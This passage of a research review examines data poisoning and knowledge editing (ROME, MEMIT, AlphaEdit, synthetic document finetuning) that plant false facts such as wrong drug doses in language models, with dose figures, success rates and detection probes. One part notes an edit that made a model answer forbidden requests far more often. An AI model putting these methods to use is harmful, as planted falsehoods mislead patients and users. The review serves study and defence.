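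A secret trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so $n_{\text{true}}$ is zero and 250 of them give a probability of 1, however large the training set is. Suppose that 250 documents place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and 10,000 place it in Paris. The probability is then about 2.4%. With 20 times as much ordinary text, 200,000 documents would place the tower in Paris, and the probability would fall to about 0.12%.

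Real models do not follow this formula exactly, but it helps identify which facts are most vulnerable. Alber and colleagues found that common terms such as depression and stroke were among the most frequent medical concepts in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. A false claim about a little-known drug therefore competes with fewer accurate passages.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, but they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Later work on how pre-training attacks scale, such as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), again used gibberish and a change of language. Souly and colleagues did not test planted falsehoods, so citing their 250 documents as the number needed to plant one extends the result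 beyond what they tested.

### Tests with beliefs and real misinformation

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the question of whether planted text can teach a claim. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked first how much text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

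$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments remained after software extracted the plain text. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for language and quality. Combined, these rates give about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training set. This is roughly an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker comments wherever possible and that no moderators or spam filters remove the comments.

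Graf and colleagues trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. At a dose of 0.1%, the largest model rated statements favouring the promoted company as more probable than those favouring its rival 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5% without the planted text. After ordinary instruction training, this fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction training, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

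This result is more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues' result because it suggests that standard chatbot training removes most of the bias, especially in larger models. The evidence is thin, though. Even the largest model was very small by current standards, and the test used only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points may be noise. A preference between car makers is also probably easier to shift than a fact, because there is no consensus on the rest of the web about which is better. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to comment on 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 documents into the training data, but they take the figure of 250 from the gibberish experiments, and a false fact could require far more pages.

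Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers further trained a pre-trained Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts. They repeated the training three times and asked each resulting model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

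The models claimed arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false claims were replies to these, so the false claims did not require a trigger phrase or a leading question.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a tester who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out why the numbers varied, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, while passages with the wrong number but accurate wording about charges led to none.

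A hundred passages is fewer than 250, but they made up 1.76% of the additional training text, more than 1,000 times the lowest share that worked for Alber and colleagues. They also came at the end of training, so no large body of later text diluted them. The experiment is a good model of what happens when a developer fine-tunes on carelessly selected social media posts, but it doesn't show how many web pages it would take to plant the same story in a large model during pre-training.

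### Campaigns on the open web

People are already publishing text to influence AI models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages and produce millions of articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of its tests. But a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found that chatbots repeated the disinformation in only about 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in about 8%, mostly on topics that few reliable sources had covered.

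Both tests recorded only chatbots' answers, so neither shows that the network had changed a model's weights. Several of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests they found them through web search. The invented hot-dog contest reached Google and ChatGPT in the same way. The same apparently happened in 2020, when, as Tian and Rizoiu recount, Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers that it had drawn from misleading websites.

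A model's false answer can come from a web page it retrieved or from its weights, and the two require different remedies. If the answer disappears when a tester switches off web search, it probably came from a retrieved page, and the company can block the site at once. If the answer remains, the claim may be in the weights, and blocking the site will not remove it. Even then, the campaign may not be the source, since the model could have learned the claim from other outlets or made it up. To show that a campaign had changed the weights, researchers would need access to the training data or a comparison between models trained with and without the campaign's text.

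Poison Fountain, a project The Register reported on in January 2026, targets model training by asking website owners to serve faulty text, much of it computer code with subtle errors, to the programs that collect training data. A Reddit community promotes the project. Its aim is to make models worse in general (availability poisoning) rather than to teach them one chosen claim.

The number of pages such a campaign publishes is a poor measure of its success. A site's owner does not need an open comment section, but the text still has to pass the filters that removed most of the documents in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. Those filters measure writing quality, not accuracy. When Graf and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the surviving text, as some developers now do to improve their training data, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false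 or biased claims.

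## How well the attacks work: repeating, rephrasing and reasoning

Published success rates for editing attacks range from under 10% to 100%, partly because researchers ask different kinds of questions about the planted fact and score the answers differently. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, but still name the Seine as the nearest river.

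### One edited fact, five kinds of question

Suppose an attacker has changed (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris) to (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Rome). Each measure uses a different kind of question.

| Measure | Example question | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Paraphrase success | Which city should I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
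| Portability, tested with another name | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Portability, tested with a consequence | Which river is nearest to the Eiffel Tower? | The Tiber |
| Locality | Where is the Louvre? | The same as before the edit |
| Multi-hop accuracy | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |

A multi-hop question joins several facts in a chain, so that the object of one is the subject of the next:

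$$(\text{Eiffel Tower}, \text{is located in}, \text{Rome}) \;\rightarrow\; (\text{Rome}, \text{has river}, \text{Tiber})$$

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of such questions, each based on a chain of two to four facts. It reports three scores. Edit-wise success is the share of planted facts that the model can recall when asked about each one separately. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains for which it can recall every fact, planted or not. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which it gets the final answer right in at least one of three wordings of the question.

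Researchers use the word "portability" for two different abilities. Chen and colleagues test whether an edit carries over to another name for the subject, for example by asking what "immunizations" contain after an edit about vaccines. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests portability with chains of up to six facts. A model can pass the first test if the new name produces a key similar to the old one, but the second requires it to reason from the planted fact.

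Locality scores also depend on which questions are asked. Yang and colleagues test whether an edit about whom Grete Stern married changes the model's answer about when London's clock tower was built. Single edits did well on this easy test. Huang and colleagues ask about the edited subject instead, for example who runs OpenAI after an edit about its chief scientist.

How answers are scored can matter even more than which question is asked. Many studies measure the share of tokens that match the target answer. Suppose an attack plants the false dose "8,000 mg", which a model splits into the four tokens "8", ",", "000" and "mg". An unaltered model that correctly answers "4,000 mg" would match three of the four tokens and score 75%, even though it never gave the false dose.

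Yang and colleagues measured the effect of such rules by tightening them one at a time. They used ROME to insert the correct answers to 3,000 questions into Llama 3 8B, one edit at a time. The score started at 98.5% and fell with each change:

1. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt lowered it to 93.0%.
2. The software had been feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. When the model had to continue from its own tokens, it scored 85.1%.
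3. Having another model judge the answer, with no credit for matching tokens, gave 78.3%.
4. Letting the model write until it stopped by itself gave 55.6%.

On the full set of 10,467 questions, ROME scored 69% under realistic marking. Across six methods and three models, the average fell from about 96% to 39%. A score near 100% may therefore mean only that the planted answer comes first when the test supplies the rest of the conditions.

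### Medical falsehoods

Han and colleagues tested their attack on 1,025 biomedical facts covering 928 topics. They had GPT-4o write 5,125 test prompts and asked a doctor with 12 years' experience to check 50 of the entries. The doctor found 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. They attacked GPT-J, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Meditron 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text. Each model has fewer than 10 billion weights, and the attack changed about 1.1% of those weights.

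A typical prompt began "Insulin is a common medication that treats", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar, the correct answer) and "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar, the false one). After the attack, the average probability of the correct answer fell and the average probability of the false answer rose sharply, for both the original prompts and reworded ones. This is good evidence that the attack affects more than the model's response to one exact wording.

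Han and colleagues also write that the model can reason about the manipulated fact. To test this, they asked about other aspects of each subject and let the model write freely. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in several contexts as a treatment for high blood sugar. They used a language model trained on biomedical text to measure how similar each passage was to the false statement. The similarity rose after the attack, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was about $10^{-241}$.

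The tiny probability rules out chance but does not measure the size of the effect. Similarity is also a poor test of reasoning. A passage that repeatedly mentions high blood sugar will resemble the statement "Nitroprusside treats hyperglycemia" whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from it. The experiment shows that the falsehood spreads into longer answers, which is dangerous for patients, but not that the model can work out what would follow if the claim were true.

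For the study's best-known result, Han and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam. They wrote a false statement related to each question, 1,048 in all, and compared the model's answers before and after inserting the statements. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently. Both versions always output the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

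A changed answer is not necessarily a wrong one. Suppose that the original model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right and that the attack changes 360 answers, spread evenly over right and wrong ones. It then spoils 216 correct answers. It also changes 144 wrong ones, and if each moves at random to one of the other three options, 48 of them become correct. The model now gets

$$600 - 216 + 48 = 432$$

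questions right, so accuracy falls by 16.8 percentage points, less than half of 36. The real fall could be larger or smaller, depending on which answers changed. The figure also means that 64% of answers stayed the same even though the researchers had written a falsehood for every question. And the paper describes a single altered version of the model. If that version carried all 1,048 falsehoods, general damage from so many edits may account for some of the changes.

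The "data poisoning" that did worse than the edit was only fine-tuning on the single false statement, not on a poisoned corpus. One version of the fine-tuning included the attention weights.

Editing can also make a model answer requests it would usually refuse. Han and colleagues edited Llama 3 to link sensitive topics to an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is how to", which raised the share of forbidden requests it answered from 2% to 58%.

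### Familiar and obscure falsehoods

Chen and colleagues tested whether a subject's familiarity affects how well the attacks work. They compared 100 commonsense falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", with 100 long-tail falsehoods, which use rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", which links bone-forming cells to the insulation of nerve fibres. The long-tail set has 20 statements each from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the planted one, which avoids giving credit for stray matching tokens. But the models were instructed to reply with a word or short phrase, so the test missed errors that would show up in a longer answer.

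Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to insert, and they repeat this in the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. But their scores are more mixed when averaged over the five models they tested.

| Method and kind of falsehood | Direct question | Reworded question | Other name for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, commonsense | 73.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
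| ROME, long-tail | 65.2% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning, commonsense | 60.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning, long-tail | 50.6% | 36.6% | 31.6% |

With ROME, models gave the planted answer to reworded questions almost equally often for both kinds of falsehood. On direct questions, which kind succeeded more often depended on the model. Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer for 90% of commonsense falsehoods and 52% of long-tail ones, while Vicuna 7B gave it for 75% and 80%. The large gap is in the last column, and the questions may partly explain it. To test the claim that tachyons decay into photons, Chen and colleagues asked what "hypothetical particles" decay into. Many other particles are also hypothetical, so a model could have learned the planted claim and still reasonably give a different answer.

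An honest model could fairly give the planted answer to some of the reworded questions. One asks what "is claimed to be contained in vaccines", and "microchips" is a fair answer. This may be why the unedited Llama 3 gave the planted answer to 10% of reworded questions but only 1% of direct ones.

If commonsense falsehoods really are easier to insert, the reason may be that many are existing rumours. A model's training data probably includes the claim that vaccines contain microchips, if only in articles that debunk it, but is unlikely to include the claim that osteoblasts impede myelination. Mao and colleagues also found commonsense falsehoods easier to insert, but they drew on the dataset that Chen and colleagues had built, so their result is not independent confirmation.

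Chen and colleagues single out two combinations of method and model in which the attack often failed. Fine-tuning made Mistral 7B v0.2 give the planted answer to only 35% of direct questions about commonsense falsehoods and 16% about long-tail ones. On Alpaca 7B, ROME reached 45% for commonsense falsehoods and 53% for long-tail ones. Fine-tuning also did poorly on the older Mistral 7B v0.1, reaching only 29% for commonsense falsehoods.

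Each of these models was vulnerable to the other method. ROME reached 73% on Mistral v0.2 and 85% on v0.1 for commonsense falsehoods, and fine-tuning reached 78% on Alpaca. Resistance depends on both the model and the method, so an attacker who fails with one method can try another.

### Near-perfect recall with heavy side effects

EditRisk-Bench, a benchmark that Mao and colleagues published in May 2026, combines existing datasets to compare several editing methods on the same models. The table gives its results for ROME. Each arrow points from the score before the edit to the score after it. The last two columns come from a separate set of multi-hop questions.

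| Model | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Planted fact recalled | Multi-hop answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.97% → 99.11% | 22.14% → 58.40% | 41.72% | 23.70% → 100% | 15.62% → 20.96% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.39% → 87.23% | 25.54% → 53.87% | 50.34% | 27.48% → 86.13% | 21.54% → 24.34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.21% → 99.35% | 21.91% → 55.97% | 41.46% | 22.76% → 98.86% | 16.71% → 18.31% |
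| Llama 2 7B | 24.02% → 83.21% | 25.96% → 38.69% | 65.40% | 26.99% → 99.53% | 21.11% → 22.85% |

After being edited with ROME, Llama 3 almost always gave the planted answer to the target question. The edits succeeded a little over half the time when a question used a related form, such as another name for the subject. They also changed 58% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

The scores before the edit are suspiciously high. An unaltered Llama 3 should almost never give the specific falsehood an attacker has chosen, and in tests by Chen and colleagues it did so for 1% or 2% of direct questions. A score of 22% before the edit would make sense if the marking gave partial credit for matching tokens. In that case, some of the 99.11% may also come from answers that only partly match the falsehood.

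MEMIT matched ROME on Qwen2.5 but reached only 72.06% on Llama 3. Knowledge Neuron, an older method that alters individual neurons, barely changed edit success.

WISE, the added-memory method that Mao and colleagues count as in-context editing, has the best single-question scores, with 100% edit success, 98.64% portability and 100% locality on Llama 3. Yang and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B could write freely, WISE produced the right answer to only 12% of questions, compared with 91% under the usual lenient marking. The two studies inserted different facts, but such a wide gap suggests that the perfect scores are largely due to the test.

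Mao and colleagues also report that outdated or updated facts, such as a change of prime minister, are easier to insert than invented ones. After ROME edits to Llama 3, multi-hop accuracy was 45.61% for such facts and 20.96% for invented ones. They attribute this to plausibility, but there are two simpler explanations. First, about three-quarters of the questions about updates have only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about invented facts. Second, Zhong and colleagues collected the updates from changes to the database Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. Meta released Llama 3 a year later, so the model may have learned many of them in ordinary training.

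### Why a two-step question can defeat an edit

On multi-hop questions, the edited Llama 3 recalled every planted fact and still got about four in five final answers wrong. Part of the reason may be that it lacked the other facts in the chain. Mao and colleagues define instance-wise accuracy slightly differently from Zhong and colleagues, as the average accuracy on the single facts that make up each question. For ROME on Llama 3 it was 59.40%. Take a two-step question with one planted fact. If the model always recalls the planted fact, an average of 59.4% means that it gets the other one right in only

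$$2 \times 59.4\% - 100\% = 18.8\%$$

of cases. A model that reasoned perfectly from what it knew would then also get about 19% of such questions right. The real set mixes questions with two to four steps and different numbers of edits, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the low final score weak evidence of a failure to reason. Zhong and colleagues had checked that GPT-J knew the unedited facts. Llama 3 may not have known them all, or the edit may have disturbed them.

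The original experiments on GPT-J separate the two problems better. The models could usually recall the facts they needed but rarely combined them to reach the right answer. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6% of the questions, yet it answered only 7.4% of them correctly. Before the edits, it had given the true answer to 40.5%. Vicuna 7B could recall all the facts for 92.1% of the questions and answered 6.9% correctly.

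The Eiffel Tower example shows how this can happen. ROME stores the new fact in one layer, at the last token of the subject's name. What goes wrong depends on whether the planted fact comes first or second in the chain of reasoning.

Planted fact first: "Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?"

1. At "Tower", the edited layer receives the right key and returns the value that leads to "Rome".
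2. Later layers should now use Rome to find the Tiber.
3. But the search for the new value aimed at a high probability of "Rome" and did not test any further step. The push towards that word can be so strong that the model answers "Rome" and never gets to the river.

Planted fact second: "In which city is the iron tower that opened at the 1889 World's Fair?"

1. The question never names the Eiffel Tower, so the key that the edit responds to does not appear in the early layers.
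2. The model works out which tower the question means, but only in the middle layers and at the end of the question.
3. By then the computation has passed the edited layer. Deeper MLP layers, which nobody has changed, supply "Paris".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the second failure in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model gives the new capital when asked directly, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. They examined an unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers, while it answered two-step questions. Information about the unnamed subject (here Spain) peaked at layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the unnamed subject in the output of MLP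 layers 17 to 21 made the answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had a negligible effect. Editing methods usually change GPT-J at layer 6, well before all of these layers.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested both orders. They edited GPT-J at different depths and used prompts that encouraged it to answer without writing out its reasoning. The table shows the share of two-step questions it got right.

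| Layer edited | Planted fact comes first | Planted fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The pattern fits the explanation, because an early edit leaves enough layers for a further reasoning step, and a late edit can still affect a subject that the model has only just worked out. However, the model recalls the planted fact itself less often after a late edit, because the key for the same subject varies more with the wording in deeper layers. Recall dropped from about 80–93% with an edit at layer 5 to about 30% at layer 20.

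The researchers also measured how often the model output the intermediate answer. With the edit at layer 5, the model got 85 questions right. When they removed the intermediate answer from the output, the number rose to 121, so the intermediate answer had been blocking about 30% of the potentially correct answers, compared with 3% in the unedited model. After the edit, the true answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases.

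An attacker could try to cover both orders by writing the fact into several layers. With copies in six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the model preferred the true answer on only 17.0% of questions about similar subjects, down from 76.3%, and its writing became repetitive, so users would soon notice that something was wrong.

A model can score well on multi-hop questions without going through the steps, because it may already know the final answer. GPT-J, for example, might have stored "the Seine" directly with the Eiffel Tower. Huang and colleagues found signs of this when they used editing to correct real errors in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Before editing, the models got all the single facts wrong but correctly answered some of the longer questions that depended on them. Most editing methods lowered accuracy on the longer questions,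 and only in-context editing raised it slightly.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Most current models can reason in writing before they answer, which removes one of the obstacles. A model that first writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can then work out which river runs through Rome as a separate question. If a question describes a subject without naming it, the model can write the name while reasoning, which can trigger the edit. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that prompting GPT-J to reason step by step modestly improved its accuracy after ROME edits, from 7.4% to 19.9%.

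*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) tested edits on four models, including Qwen 3.5. When the models had to answer directly, those edited with ROME and MEMIT overfitted strongly, giving the planted answer to other questions about the same subject more than half the time. But when the test had them reason step by step, the same edited models could often combine the planted fact with others and reach the right conclusion in fluent text. An edit that scores poorly on direct questions may therefore still be useful for reasoning.

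Written reasoning can also work against the attacker. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. When a planted fact contradicted the image, the models identified the conflict in their written reasoning and rejected the planted fact, even though the edit had stored it correctly. It is unclear how often this would happen with a text-only question about a drug dose, where there is no image to check against.

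### What nobody has tested on large current models

Mao and colleagues write that advanced models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 can be highly vulnerable to malicious editing, and that stronger reasoning may even help a planted fact spread. Their multi-hop scores reach 69.49% for GPT-4 and 70.08% for R1, but all of their figures come from in-context methods. The highest come from *PokeMQA* (2023), which handles much of the task for the model by breaking a question into smaller ones and having the model state an answer to each. With IKE, which only puts the new claim in the prompt with some examples, the scores were 29.22% for GPT-4 and 28.93% for R1.

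The evidence on weight edits comes from much smaller models. Han and colleagues listed their limit of 10 billion weights as a weakness of their study, and Chen and colleagues named Llama 3 70B as a model to test next. Mao and colleagues edited models with at most 8 billion weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) edited a reasoning model, but it was an 8-billion-weight Llama trained to imitate R1.

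Gu et al. and Maksimov et al. worked with newer and larger models, up to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They measured edit success, generalization to paraphrases, and locality. Their results support the claim that an attacker can make a fairly recent open-weight model repeat a falsehood even when the prompt is reworded. Neither group tested whether the models could use a planted fact in a longer chain of reasoning, or whether success rates stay as high in models with hundreds of billions of weights.

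There is just as little evidence for the opposite claim, that edits are too shallow to affect a large model's reasoning. The clearest cases of edits failing to do so come from GPT-J, a model from 2021, under prompts that discouraged it from writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 would be a good model for settling the question, because it writes out its reasoning and anyone can download and edit its weights.

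## Whether the false fact survives challenge, further training and contact with other models

A nurse might doubt a chatbot's false claim that the daily limit for acetaminophen is 8,000 mg and ask whether it is sure. One altered model might withdraw the figure, while another might defend it with invented studies. Slocum and colleagues call this difference belief depth, meaning how far an inserted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps the fact under challenge, and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true facts. "Belief" here refers only to behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger, who reused these tests in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), say a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

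### The false facts and how the researchers inserted them

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle: a technical claim that fails on inspection | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
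| An event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| An event after the training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F counts as egregious. In the full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

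The researchers inserted each fact separately into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by prompting, direct editing and SDF. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (text that software places before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they split the story behind each fact into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to replace the object of each claim, for example changing 350°F to 450°F. For SDF, they used 40,000 documents per fact.

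### Using the claim in other tasks

Three tests measured whether a model used the claim without being asked about it directly. In the downstream tasks, the model had to do a job that depended on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven. The causal questions were about a consequence of the claim, such as the rules for avoiding burns in a commercial bakery. In the Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a chain of assumptions), the model had to estimate a quantity such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

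Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one. The score was

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

and left out ambiguous responses. If 30 of 100 responses fitted the false version, 10 fitted the true one and 60 fitted neither, the score would be 75%, although a user would meet the claim only 30 times. The judge also followed different rules in different tests. An answer about bakery safety that mentioned no false details counted as true, but a Fermi estimate that mentioned no details from either version counted as ambiguous. A high Fermi score therefore shows which version a model uses when it mentions one at all.

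Both prompting and SDF made the model use most of the claims in all three tests, although they worked less well for egregious claims in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One of the subtle claims was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered by Dr Elena Marconi. The researchers asked the models whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, without mentioning Marconi or Fibonacci. The SDF model recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed both options and did not mention the effect.

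SDF claims also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, at about the same rate as in English, although all the training documents were in English. The scores for events after the training data cutoff are less informative because the true events were surprising, so even the unaltered model often rated the false versions as more likely.

### Challenging the claim

Prompted models and SDF models behaved much alike until somebody questioned the claim. Slocum and colleagues applied several kinds of pressure:

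- A system prompt warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles.
- The researchers showed the model a passage that recommended 450°F and asked what was false in it.
- A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

The warning lowered the belief rate only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted models. The debates had similar results. After SDF on the false Kansas result, the model defended the invented 52–48 vote to the end and found an explanation for each objection. The prompted model made the same claim at first but ended by apologising for a story that did not make sense.

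Egregious claims were brittle even after SDF. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In another test, researchers showed models a full true account and a full false account and asked which was more likely. Neither prompting nor SDF made models choose the false account at a high rate when the claim was egregious. A model might therefore write 450°F into a recipe and still identify the mistake when asked to check it. One plausible reason is that the model's weights still contain a lot of ordinary knowledge about baking, which it uses when asked for criticism.

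Making a model reason more did not consistently reduce how often it believed the false facts. Slocum and colleagues inserted six of the facts into Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They prompted it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to think for a simulated period of five seconds to a working day. They also forced it to reason for a fixed number of tokens. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself, so the test is weak evidence about newer models that can reason productively for much longer.

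Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models adopted the false claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Labeling the training documents as false also did little to help. When every document began with a warning that somebody had written it to make a model believe something untrue, the models adopted the egregious claims less strongly, but not the others.

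Detailed evidence worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, SDF models stopped making many of their false claims. But when the search returned the false account, the unaltered model's answers also shifted toward it, even though its weights contained the true one. A chatbot that looks up doses in a reliable source may therefore give the right answer even if its weights contain a false one, but it could give the planted dose whenever the search fails.

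Sutradhar and Roger later tested SDF on Qwen3-8B, using 25 models, each trained on a different false fact. A user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Claims taught through SDF again held up better than claims given in the prompt.

They also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any new claim in that tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the model used the claim without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. These beliefs held up less well under challenge than those implanted by SDF, but someone who controls both the training and the system prompt could use this method to choose the falsehood after training.

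### What the internal vectors show

A model could learn to say 450°F while its internal vectors still marked the statement as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector at the last token of a statement, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ here is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the probe to 200 true and false statements about subjects such as airlines and artists. They then applied it to the inserted facts and counted a success when it classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false. Prompting and SDF both achieved this for most claims, though less often for the egregious ones.

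In a harder test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts that they had not inserted. For each of the 60 topics, they fitted a probe to the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They used this adversarial probe to look for any direction that separates inserted falsehoods from true statements. They inserted the true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising recent training on synthetic text.

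The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed eight, all inserted with SDF: the five events after the end of the training data and three of the five events before it. When the researchers left out the inserted true facts, the probe caught more of the earlier events, presumably because it could also use traces of the synthetic text.

A successful probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have responded to the documents' style.

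Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly, using a Jacobian lens to estimate which words the vectors in a model's middle layers pointed towards and counting words such as "false" and "wrong". In SDF models, these words were no more prominent for the model's own inserted claim than for true facts, but they still appeared for other false claims. This is consistent with the success of the adversarial probes, which can use any difference between the vectors, including differences unrelated to falsity.

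### Why direct edits did worse here and better for Han and colleagues

Han and colleagues found that their rank-one edit beat fine-tuning on every measure. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF, a form of fine-tuning, clearly beat direct editing, but the two studies used the same terms for very different procedures.

| | Han and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | One rank-one edit per short statement | AlphaEdit, with many edits for one long story |
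| Fine-tuning | One layer, on the bare statement | 40,000 varied documents and as many web pages |
| Models | Four with fewer than 10 billion weights | Mainly one with 70 billion |
| What counts as success | Matching the target's tokens, including in reworded and related prompts, and leaving unrelated answers alone | Using the claim in tasks, keeping it under challenge, and vectors like those of true facts |

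Han and colleagues used a weak baseline, because repeating a single sentence teaches a model little beyond the sentence itself. Their tests were also easier than the other study's. They took consistent answers to reworded prompts as evidence that the model was not merely parroting, but in the other study, models given the facts in a prompt also answered consistently until they were challenged.

Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit for a task it was not designed for. It works best with short subjects and objects, but a fact such as the Kansas vote involves a date, a place, a margin and consequences. If a sentence left out the context, the model did not connect it with the rest of the story. If it included the context, the key at the end of the subject's name also carried information about all the words before it, so the edit tied the new fact to those words as well as to the subject. Adding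 edits with different wordings did not reliably help.

Slocum and colleagues may also not have tested the standard editing method. They describe changing the MLP layer's up-projection matrix, normally the first of its two matrices, whereas Fang and colleagues' method changes the second. This could just be an error in the description.

The results are compatible, since a rank-one edit can make a model repeat a short falsehood and SDF can make it use and defend a whole story. Neither study compared ROME with SDF on the same single claim, so the size of ROME's disadvantage is unknown. SDF also has side effects. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, training on one false fact left scores on three general benchmarks unchanged but made the model worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from fictional ones.

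### Further training

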